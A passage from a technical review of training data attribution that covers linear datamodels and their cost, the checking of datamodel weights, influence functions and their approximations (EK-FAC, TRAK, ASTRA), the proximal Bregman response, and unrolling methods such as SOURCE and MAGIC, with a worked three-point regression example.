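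Linear datamodels therefore work well when interactions are small. Saunshi and colleagues argue that they should be small if similar training sets produce similar models. Take two random subsets whose overlap depends on a number $\rho$, which is 0 for independent subsets and 1 for identical ones. At $p = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, for instance, the second subset contains on average 55% of the first. The average product of the two outcomes is

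$$h(\rho)=\mathbb{E}[f(S)f(S')]=\sum_k B_k\rho^k,$$

where $B_k$ is the sum of $\hat f_T^2$ over groups of $k$ examples. At $\rho = 0.1$, the contribution of pairs shrinks to a hundredth and that of triples to a thousandth. If $h(\rho)$ is still close to $h(1)$, interactions can't account for much of the total:

$$\frac{\sum_{k\ge 2}B_k}{\sum_k B_k}\le\frac{1-h(\rho)/h(1)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The same idea can be used to measure how good the best linear datamodel would be without fitting it. One estimates $h$ at several values of $\rho$, fits a low-degree polynomial to find $B_0$ and $B_1$, and subtracts them from $h(1)$. The number of training runs needed depends on the required precision but not on the number of examples. In a test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 36,000 training runs, the interaction share was below 0.1 for almost half of 1,000 test images. The fit was worst for images near the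 decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

This result is weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems, because the total includes $B_0$, the square of the average margin. If an image has an average margin of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 across subsets, its interaction share can't exceed 0.01, even if none of the variation is linear. This may also partly explain why images near the boundary look worse, since their $B_0$ is small. A developer wants to forecast the variation, so a more useful measure would leave out $B_0$.

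A linear datamodel predicts poorly when the network's output depends on a threshold. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly only if more than half of 20 related training images are present, and each has a 75% chance of inclusion. The network is right 98.6% of the time, but deleting 10 of the related images lowers this to zero. Because a single image rarely changes the outcome, the best linear datamodel gives each a weight of about 0.02 and predicts a drop of only 0.15. Saunshi and colleagues prove that for thresholds like this one, the gap can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

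Using the margin can avoid this problem. If the probability of a correct answer follows a smooth S-shaped curve as related images are added, its log-odds follow a straight line, and the effects add up exactly. The margin is closely related to the log-odds, which may explain why Ilyas and his co-authors had such good results with it. Using the margin won't help when the examples interact, as duplicates do.

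### The cost

Using 50% of the training data for each network, a machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 CIFAR-10 networks a day, so 300,000 took about a week of machine time. Across all four fractions, the researchers trained over three million networks. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) notes that even a less demanding use, removing the effect of some training data from a model, took more than 10,000.

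The 300,000 networks came to six per training image. At that rate, the developer's 10,000 examples would require 60,000 fine-tuning runs, or almost seven years of processor time if each run took an hour on one processor. Fewer runs might be enough if only a few examples matter, because the number of runs the lasso needs grows mainly with the number of important examples. But a large language model has billions of pretraining passages, and few organisations can afford even a second full training run, so fitting one weight per example is infeasible for such models. Fitting one weight per group of examples is more practical, and regressions on data mixtures do something similar.

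### Checking someone else's datamodel

If only a few organisations can afford to fit datamodels, others need a way to check those datamodels. Suppose a company pays people for their data in proportion to its datamodel weights. An outsider could train on some random subsets and measure the error of the company's predictions, but that wouldn't show whether better weights exist. The company might have found weights with an error of 0.022, then halved them all to save money, which raised the error to 0.22.

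Karchmer and colleagues designed a protocol that compares the error of the company's datamodel weights with the lowest error any linear datamodel could achieve. It estimates that lowest error with a method from Saunshi and colleagues, so nobody has to trust the company's regression. The outsider sends the company a list of random subsets and seeds, keeping secret which ones it will check. The company trains a model on each and returns the models along with its datamodel weights. The outsider repeats the secretly chosen runs and stops if any result differs. If they all match, the outsider uses the company's models to estimate the lowest error and trains some models of its own to measure the error of the submitted weights. It accepts the weights if the two errors are close.

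A company that falsifies many runs will probably fail the spot checks, and falsifying only a few would not change the estimate enough to matter. To verify that the error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, the outsider needs a number of runs proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, however large the dataset is. Without the company's help, it would need about $1/\varepsilon^3$.

This guarantee is weaker for individual contributors. If inclusion is coded as +1 and exclusion as −1, and each subset contains half of the data, the excess error equals the sum of the squared errors in the weights. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the outsider could accept weights that are correct for everyone except one person, whose weight is off by 0.1. Ruling out an error of 0.01 in one person's weight would need $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, or about 100 million runs before constant factors. The protocol is therefore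 better suited to checking overall accuracy than each payment. It also assumes that the outsider can afford to train the model and can reproduce the company's runs closely enough to compare them. The paper proves these guarantees but reports no experiments.

### Newer datamodels

Heidari and colleagues' nonlinear datamodel for groups of data tried to capture interactions that linear datamodels miss, and so did *ProxySPEX* (2025), which fitted nonlinear datamodels to CIFAR-10 networks. *ProxySPEX* found that very similar training images can partly replace one another, and that images from different classes can have more effect together. Its evidence was a set of examples for randomly selected test images, which doesn't show how much the forecasts improved.

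*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) studied whole training tasks, which are far fewer than individual examples. It replaced the linear function with a kernel regression, which predicts the result for a new combination of tasks from the results for similar combinations. The linear datamodeling score rose by an average of over 42% on modular arithmetic, by 25% on a coin-flip reasoning task for a language model, and only from 0.76 to 0.80 on a reinforcement learning problem. Nonlinear functions seem to help most where linear ones predict poorly.

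Other researchers have reduced the compute required. *DataMIL* (2025) used datamodels to choose demonstrations for training robots. It estimated the weights with metagradients, which are derivatives taken through the training process, instead of retraining on thousands of subsets. This still took several times as much compute as training once on all the data. The resulting robots performed better than those trained on data chosen by several existing methods.

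## Estimating influence from a finished model's gradients

Fitting a datamodel takes thousands of training runs. An influence function instead estimates the effect of a data change from a single finished model, using the gradients and curvature of the loss at its trained parameters. This takes far less compute, but the derivation relies on assumptions that usually don't hold for neural networks.

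### The influence formula

Suppose training finds the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the weighted sum of the losses, $\sum_j w_j\ell_j(\theta)$. At the minimum, the weighted gradients cancel out:

$$\sum_j w_j\nabla\ell_j(\theta)=0.$$

If $w_i$ rises slightly, they no longer cancel, and the minimum moves to where they do. Differentiating the equation with respect to $w_i$ gives

$$\nabla\ell_i+H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw_i}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta}{dw_i}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

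where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a change in the measured quantity:

$$\frac{df}{dw_i}=-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted effect of removal is $+\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$.

The example's gradient, $\nabla\ell_i$, measures how strongly that example pushes on the parameters. It is close to zero if the model already fits the example well. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a movement. The parameters move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, but they can move a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of the measured quantity, $\nabla\phi$, then gives the effect of that movement on the output. An example can shift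 the parameters a lot without influencing a particular answer, if moving them in that direction doesn't change the answer.

### A regression with three points

The formula is easy to check on a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, fitted to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) with loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$. The best slope is 23/14, or about 1.643, and the Hessian is the sum of the squared $x$ values, 14. The measured quantity $\phi$ is the slope, so $\nabla\phi=1$.

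At $x=3$ the line predicts 4.929, which is 1.071 too low. The gradient of that point's loss is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214, and dividing by 14 gives an estimated change in slope of −0.230 from removing the point. The two remaining points lie on a line with slope 1, so removing the third point actually changes the slope by −0.643, nearly three times the estimate.

| Point removed | Influence estimate | Leverage | Estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) | True change |
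|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.046 | 1/14 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| (2,2) | 0.184 | 4/14 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| (3,6) | −0.230 | 9/14 | −0.643 | −0.643 |

The error arises because the formula divides by the full curvature of 14, when removing the third point takes away 9 and leaves only 5. A point's leverage is its share of the curvature, so dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage replaces 14 with 5 and gives the exact answer. The first point contributes only 1 of the 14, so its uncorrected estimate is already close. The uncorrected estimates rank the three changes correctly but are all too small.

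### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose making this correction for every example and adding up the corrected scores to forecast the removal of a group. For logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions, the leverage is

$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the example's list of input features and $p_i$ is the predicted probability. The correction is no longer exact, because the curvature now changes as the parameters move, but it needs no further matrix inversion.

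In an ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.001, so the correction hardly matters. It matters a lot when there are nearly as many parameters as examples.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on five tasks, among them telling dogs from fish and spam from ordinary email. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to 1,600 to 9,600 examples, each with 512 to 3,294 features. They then removed 0.1% to 5% of the training set, at random or in clusters of similar examples, and refitted the model. The rescaled predictions were nearly always close to the true changes, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On sounds from the ESC-50 collection, the rescaled predictions were still noticeably off. The two methods agreed when there were many more examples than features, or when strong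 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) kept the curvature from changing much.

These results help explain why influence scores often rank removals correctly but misestimate the size of their effects. If most examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same number and doesn't change the ranking. This doesn't hold when leverage varies. On pictures of cats and dogs, groups chosen in different ways needed different corrections, and the uncorrected scores ranked the removals wrongly.

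Rescaling the scores could matter for the developer with 10,000 support examples, since even one low-rank correction to a language model can have 131,000 adjustable numbers. This is a guess, because Rubinstein and Hopkins tested only logistic regression. For linear regression on random data, their theory guarantees a small relative error only when the number of removed examples is well below $n/\sqrt d$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of parameters. With 9,600 examples and 2,048 features, $n/\sqrt d$ is about 200. That error is also measured against a single Newton step for the whole group, an approximation that takes more computation, rather than against retraining.

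### Avoiding the full Hessian

With $d$ parameters, the Hessian has $d^2$ entries. For one low-rank correction with 131,000 parameters, that is 17 billion entries, or about 69 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The Hessian of a whole language model is too large to store, let alone invert.

The formula uses the inverse only in the product $s=H^{-1}\nabla\phi$, which is the same for every training example. After finding $s$, one multiplies it by each example's gradient. Scoring all 10,000 support examples for one measured quantity therefore takes one calculation of $s$ and roughly one pass through the data.

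Koh and Liang found $s$ by repeated correction. In the regression above, $s$ solves $14s=1$. Starting from 0 and adding 0.05 times the remaining error at each step gives 0.05, 0.065 and 0.0695, so the estimate quickly approaches 1/14, or about 0.0714. In a direction with curvature 0.14, the estimate would be only halfway to the answer after 100 steps. The step size can't be much larger, or the estimate would overshoot and diverge in the steep direction. Neural networks have both very steep and very flat directions, so the procedure can take thousands of steps for each measured quantity. Stopping early has roughly the same effect as adding curvature to every direction, which shrinks $s$ most in the flat directions.

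### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is cheap to store and invert:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs, and leaves out the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. With the usual losses, it has no negative curvature.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix.
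3. Split each layer's matrix in two. For a single input, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and the gradient that arrives at its output. K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC improves on, averages the squares of these two parts separately and multiplies the averages, as if the parts were unrelated.
4. Find the main directions of the two averaged matrices, and measure how large the gradients really are along each combination of directions. This is the eigenvalue correction, the "E" in EK-FAC.
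5. Add a small number $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Then divide the gradient of the measured quantity by the result, one direction at a time.

Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and the squared input and squared output gradient are 4 and 0 for one example, and 0 and 4 for another. Their product is 0 for both examples, so the true average is 0. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. The correction averages the products directly and gets 0.

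A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two matrices in step 3 have only 16.8 million each. The decomposition needs calculating only once per model and can be reused for every measured quantity. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with billions of parameters.

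Some of these approximations may do less harm than they seem to. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU, the curvature left out in step 1 lies only between layers, and step 2 would discard it anyway. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that EK-FAC's matrix is provably at least as close to the Gauss–Newton matrix as K-FAC's. But a closer matrix doesn't always give better attribution. In experiments with small GPT-2-style models, *Under the Influence* found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction and used plain K-FAC. It tested whether the scores picked out relevant training text, so the correction might still improve forecasts of retraining.

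### How TRAK reduces the problem to logistic regression

TRAK first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. For a classifier, it approximates the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so training the approximate network is the same as fitting a logistic regression in which each example's features are the gradient of its log-odds.

Those gradients have as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix to shorten them. A classic theorem guarantees that this approximately preserves the products between gradients, provided the shortened versions aren't too short. *TRAK* used 20,000 entries for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for a fine-tuned BERT. The method then applies the influence formula for logistic regression. If $u$ is the shortened gradient for the test example, $u_i$ the one for training example $i$, and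 $U$ the matrix of all the training ones, the score is

$$\tau_i=u^{\top}(U^{\top}U)^{-1}u_i\,(1-p_i).$$

Here $U^{\top}U$ replaces the Hessian, and $1-p_i$ makes the score small for examples that the model classifies confidently. For CIFAR-10, $U^{\top}U$ is a 20,000 by 20,000 matrix, which a modern processor can easily invert.

The full formula also divides by one minus the leverage. *TRAK* omitted this step because it had little effect on the estimates. The paper's main test, the LDS, does not measure the size of the predicted effects, so it could not have shown whether the omission made them too small.

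To reduce the effect of chance, TRAK averages over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data. Using different parts also helps with duplicates, because some networks are trained on only one copy. TRAK can also shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero. This helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on two binary classification tasks.

On image and text classifiers, TRAK (2023) had about the same LDS as datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the compute. It still requires training the extra networks, which is practical for a small fine-tuning job but not for pretraining a large model.

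### More accurate solvers

EK-FAC takes a fixed amount of compute, and adding more doesn't make it more accurate. Repeated correction becomes more accurate with more steps, but it is slow. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called ASTRA. At each step, ASTRA multiplies its current estimate of $s$ by the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, measured on a small batch, and compares the result with $\nabla\phi$. It then uses EK-FAC's approximate inverse to turn the remaining error into a correction. With the simplest settings, the first step gives exactly EK-FAC's answer and later steps improve it. Because EK-FAC already accounts for most of the difference between steep and flat directions, ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps.

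Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on small regression and image tasks and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained on 100 random halves of each training set and averaged over seeds. ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost all settings, with an LDS of around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging scores from several models often raised the LDS to 0.6. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with averaged ASTRA scores. Some of that gain may come from the averaging. EK-FAC also makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which the CIFAR-10 network uses, so the gain may well be smaller on language models.

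They also found that flat directions matter a great deal, since keeping only the steep ones clearly lowered the LDS on two sets of small images. Methods that save memory by keeping only the directions of highest curvature may therefore lose accuracy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do leave out directions with no curvature at all, because rounding errors can turn a curvature of zero into a tiny positive number, whose inverse is then huge and dominates the result. Damping is a cruder solution, and the amount of damping can change the scores substantially. A damping of 1 hardly affects a direction with curvature 14, but it halves the movement in a direction with curvature 1.

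### Why the derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has only one minimum, that training reaches it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Regularised logistic regression meets these conditions, but neural networks usually don't.

The regression can illustrate the problem with multiple minima if we write its slope as the sum of two parameters, $a+b$. Any pair that adds up to 1.643 fits the data equally well, so the loss is flat along the direction that raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount. The Hessian then has no inverse, and which pair training finds depends on where it starts. All of these pairs give the same predictions, but in a large network, parameters that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on new inputs.

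Developers also often stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting. Suppose training on the three points stops at a slope of 1.5. Removing (1,1) and continuing training to the minimum raises the slope to 1.692, a change of 0.192. Finishing the training accounts for 0.143 of this change, and removing the point accounts for only 0.049. The influence formula, applied at a slope of 1.5, estimates a change of 0.036.

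### Evidence of fragility

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much these problems matter. They removed single training examples, briefly continued training from the finished model, and compared the change in loss on a test example with the influence estimate.

On a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, whose Hessian can be computed exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small) and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell as networks became wider or deeper. On handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard deep network. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

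The general conclusion that influence estimates are unreliable for deep networks is well supported, but some of the more detailed findings are not. Each correlation on digits and CIFAR-10 came from one test image and the 40 training images with the highest scores. With so few images, a method with no predictive power would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.16 by chance, so small differences between networks mean little. Weight decay also didn't always help, since three of the five networks had higher correlations without it on CIFAR-10.

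The ImageNet result also reflects the check as much as the method. When Basu and colleagues trained the finished model for two more passes through all of the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. An effect that large could easily hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million. They suggested removing groups of examples instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments and how researchers validate influence functions. They considered the cause of the fragility still unclear.

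### The proximal Bregman response

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining from scratch. They started with retraining from scratch and changed it one step at a time until it became the influence calculation. At each step, they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved. The table gives results for ResNet-20, an image network trained on handwritten digits, and for a small transformer trained on text.

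| Source of the gap | What changes at this step | ResNet-20 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Begin from the finished model instead of from scratch | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | Penalise moving far from the finished parameters (damping) | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | Preserve the model's predictions instead of fitting the data further | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation | Replace the response with a straight line | 0.001 | 5.0 |
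| Solver | Solve the equations approximately | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The first three rows account for nearly all of the gap, and Bae and colleagues regard them as differences in the question being answered. Only the last two rows are errors in calculating the answer. For logistic regression, all five values were zero to three decimal places.

The question that remains after the first three changes is what they call the proximal Bregman response. If $\theta^s$ is the finished model's parameters, the response to removing example $i$ is the $\theta$ that minimises

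$$\sum_j D_j(\theta,\theta^s)-\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the finished model. For squared error, $D_j$ is half the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The second term falls as the loss on the removed example rises, and the third penalizes large changes in the parameters. The response therefore describes how the finished model would change if it were made to fit one example less well while its other predictions stayed much the same.

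In the regression that stopped at 1.5, the undamped response to removing (1,1) is 0.038. The influence estimate of 0.036 is close to this and far from the 0.192 that results from continuing training to the minimum.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on a tenth of a standard set of handwritten digits. For each network, they removed random training examples one at a time and compared the influence estimates with three versions of the truth. These are the rank correlations:

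| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Many researchers have since adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used it to justify its scores. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence on the proximal Bregman response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the response as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

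### What the scores are worth to a forecaster

Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It also gives researchers a clear target for testing their solvers. But the developer wants to know what will happen after retraining, and the first column of the table suggests that influence scores give almost no information about that.

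That would be too pessimistic, because the test was unusually hard. Noise between runs easily hides the effect of removing one random example. The models retrained from scratch also had 50% more training than the original, so the comparison included some effects of longer training. When Wang and colleagues removed half of the data and averaged over seeds, the effects were larger, the noise was smaller, and influence scores predicted the order of the results moderately well. Influence scores can therefore be useful for comparing the average effects of larger changes, even if they are nearly useless for predicting how one run responds to losing one example.

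The developer's plan to drop 200 careless examples falls between these two cases. Summing their scores is a reasonable way to compare this plan with dropping a different 200, especially if the scores are averages over several fine-tuned models. However, the sum is a poor estimate of how much the answers will change, because leverage tends to make it too small and damping shrinks it further. The developer could rescale the estimate using a few test removals, but a single correction factor will work only if the groups behave alike.

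Early stopping causes a different error. A developer would normally repeat the same short run on the new data, but neither training on to the minimum nor the proximal Bregman response matches that. In the regression, suppose training moves the slope up from 0 in many tiny steps and stops when it reaches 1.5. Repeating the same number of steps without (1,1) gives a slope of 1.517. The true effect is 0.017, less than half the influence estimate of 0.036. Nobody can detect this error from the finished model's gradients and curvature alone, because they don't show where training started or how long it lasted.

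## Tracing influence back through the training run

Unrolling avoids the early-stopping error by following the training run. It calculates how a slight change in one example's weight would have altered each update, then carries that effect forward through the later updates to the final parameters. In the regression that stopped at a slope of 1.5, unrolling predicts that removing (1,1) will raise the slope by 0.017, which matches the true effect.

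### How a small change passes through later steps

Plain gradient descent updates the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{j\in B_t}w_j\nabla\ell_j(\theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change with the weight $w_i$ of one example. Differentiating the update gives

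$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\,[i\in B_t],$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss and the bracket is 1 if the batch contains the example and 0 otherwise. The last term is the push the example gives when its turn comes. The first term carries earlier pushes through the step. In a direction with curvature $h$, it multiplies them by $1-\eta_t h$, so later training soon erases an effect in a steep direction and preserves one in a flat direction. If the curvature is negative, or so high that $\eta_t h$ exceeds 2, the effect grows. After the last step, multiplying $r_T$ by the gradient of the measured quantity gives the example's influence on it.

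In a small example, the regression starts at a slope of 0 and takes one step on each point, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | Point | Push on the slope | Slope afterwards | Factor applied to earlier pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | +0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| 2 | (2,2) | +0.36 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (3,6) | +1.386 | 1.846 | 0.1 |

The first point, (1,1), pushes the slope up by 0.1, but later steps shrink that push to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.006 by the end. A run without that point does finish 0.006 lower, at 1.840. If (1,1) comes last instead, the slope has already reached 1.84, and the point pulls it down by 0.084, an effect 14 times as large and in the opposite direction.

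The influence formula can't capture this, because it uses only the finished model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, note that it gives two copies of an example the same score regardless of when they appeared in training. They used a form of unrolling to study Pythia-410M, a language model trained on 1% of a large text collection. Estimated influence was very high for the first batches, then low for a long stretch, and then rose steadily towards the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the low stretch to later examples that teach the same things, making the earlier ones matter less. Choosing batches carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing them throughout, which supports the general pattern. However, the only model they retrained to check individual scores was a small network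 for handwritten digits.

### SOURCE

Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every training step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. The paper introduced an approximation called SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each.

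Consider a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\eta$, and a direction with curvature $\sigma$. The segment multiplies effects from earlier segments by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. It also adds a new effect, equal to the example's average gradient in that direction times

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

apart from a constant that depends on the size of the dataset. In steep directions this is close to $1/\sigma$, as in the influence formula. In flat directions it is close to $\eta K$, because the parameters can move only as far as the steps take them. Damping the curvature by $1/(\eta K)$ has a similar effect, so SOURCE with one segment is roughly a damped influence function, with the amount of damping set by the length of training.

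The regression that stopped at 1.5 shows why more segments can help. With exact averages, the predicted rise in the slope from removing (1,1) is 0.002 with one segment and 0.016 with three equal segments, close to the actual 0.017. The point pulls the slope up when the slope is below 1 and down when it is above 1, so averaging over the whole run nearly cancels the two pulls.

In the paper's main experiments, SOURCE used six saved checkpoints, three segments and EK-FAC's approximation of the curvature. This setup takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC alone. The researchers compared SOURCE's forecasts with the results of retrained models, averaged over seeds, on tasks ranging from small regressions to fine-tuning GPT-2. SOURCE had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions when each method could use only one training run. It still had the highest LDS on every task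 except CIFAR-10 when the researchers averaged scores from ten models.

SOURCE also did well where influence functions are least suitable. In one test, training stopped after three passes through partly corrupted data. In another, a network trained on one dataset and then a second, and the task was to forecast the effect of removing data from the first stage. Influence functions cannot separate the stages. No method did well at forecasting the effect of removing a single example, probably because that effect was small compared with the seed noise.

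### MAGIC replays the run backwards

In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC, which computes the unrolled derivative exactly for much larger models. The recursion above follows one example forward, so the developer's 10,000 examples would need 10,000 recursions. MAGIC starts from one measured quantity and works backwards, which gives every example's score in a single sweep:

1. Fix the seed and all other random choices, then train the model, saving its state at intervals. The state includes the parameters and any running averages the optimizer keeps.
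2. Compute the gradient of the measured quantity with respect to the final state. Call it $\Delta_T$.
3. Go back one step, restoring the earlier state and its batch. Calculate how each example in the batch affected the measured quantity through this update, and add the result to that example's score.
4. Differentiate through the update to turn $\Delta_{t+1}$ into $\Delta_t$, the gradient with respect to the earlier state.
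5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the beginning of training.

For plain gradient descent, step 3 adds $-\eta_t\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)^\top\Delta_{t+1}$ to the score, and step 4 sets $\Delta_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\Delta_{t+1}$. In the three-step regression, $\Delta$ starts at 1, then becomes 0.1 and 0.06. Multiplying the pushes by these numbers gives scores of 1.386 for (3,6), 0.036 for (2,2) and 0.006 for (1,1). The forecast for removing examples is the current value minus their scores, which are already in the same units.

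The backward sweep needs the states in reverse order, but storing them all is rarely practical. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages per parameter, so one state of a billion-parameter model takes about 12 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Storing every state from a run of 4,096 steps would take about 49 terabytes.

MAGIC avoids this with REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY saves a few states and recovers the others by repeating parts of the training. It divides the run into, say, 16 segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To go back through a segment, starting with the last, it trains through that segment again, divides it into 16 smaller ones, and repeats the process within them. For a run of 4,096 steps, it stores about 48 states at a time and takes about four times as many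 training steps as the original run. REPLAY works only if repeating a step always gives the same result.

### The smoothness MAGIC requires

REPLAY can compute the derivative, but the result may be useless for forecasting. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures often gave infinite derivatives, or finite ones that were little help in improving the model.

A derivative is useful for forecasting only if it changes slowly as the data changes. If raising an example's weight by 1% changes the loss by 0.001, raising it by 2% should change the loss by about 0.002. Engstrom and colleagues call training procedures with this property metasmooth. To measure it, they train once on the original data, once with a small random alteration, and once with the same alteration doubled. They then check whether each parameter moved in the same direction from the first run to the second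 as from the second to the third, giving more weight to the parameters that moved furthest. The score is 1 if they all did and −1 if they all reversed.

On ResNet-9, a small image network, the score rose when the researchers widened the network, scaled down its final outputs, or moved batch normalisation (a rescaling of a layer's values) ahead of the nonlinearity. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones.

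Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so parameters with tiny gradients can make the derivative extremely large. To avoid this for language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the square root. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the forecast then leaves out the effect of data used in those steps. Both workarounds change what the forecast covers, and a developer whose usual procedure isn't smooth would have to adopt a smoother one for the forecast to apply.

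### How accurate MAGIC's forecasts were

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random parts of the training set, retrained, and compared the actual losses with MAGIC's predictions. For ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS averaged 0.96 over 50 test images, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. They also used a low-rank method to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on roughly 270,000 instruction examples. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 over 32 multiple-choice test questions, while the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the losses well.

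Forecast accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20%. Each forecast extends a straight line from the full dataset, while the true effect curves. In the three-step regression, the scores of (1,1) and (2,2) predict that removing both points will lower the slope by 0.042. The slope actually drops by 0.046, even though each score is exactly right for removing that point alone.

Each of these forecasts was for a single model, with the original run's random choices held fixed. None of the tests involved a large pretraining run, since the two language models, one of which was GPT-2, were already pretrained and only the fine-tuning data changed.

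The single-model setting probably explains some of the gap between MAGIC and methods such as TRAK and EK-FAC. Those two methods don't use the order of the data, so at best they can forecast the average result across runs. If the scores from two runs have a correlation of $c$, a perfect forecast of the average has a correlation of about $\sqrt{c}$ with any one run. When Lee and colleagues compared runs of small language models, $c$ was at most 0.09, which would limit such a forecast to a correlation of about 0.3. If CIFAR-10 runs differ this much, 0.25 is close to the best that a forecast of the average could do.

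But this can't be the whole explanation. In the ASTRA experiments, EK-FAC also scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10 when tested against results averaged over seeds. Better methods reached 0.6, although these tests removed half of the data. Fine-tuned models also tend to vary less between seeds, so the near-zero scores on Gemma-2B are harder to explain this way. Averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds and testing all the methods against averaged results would answer the question directly, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC only on single runs.

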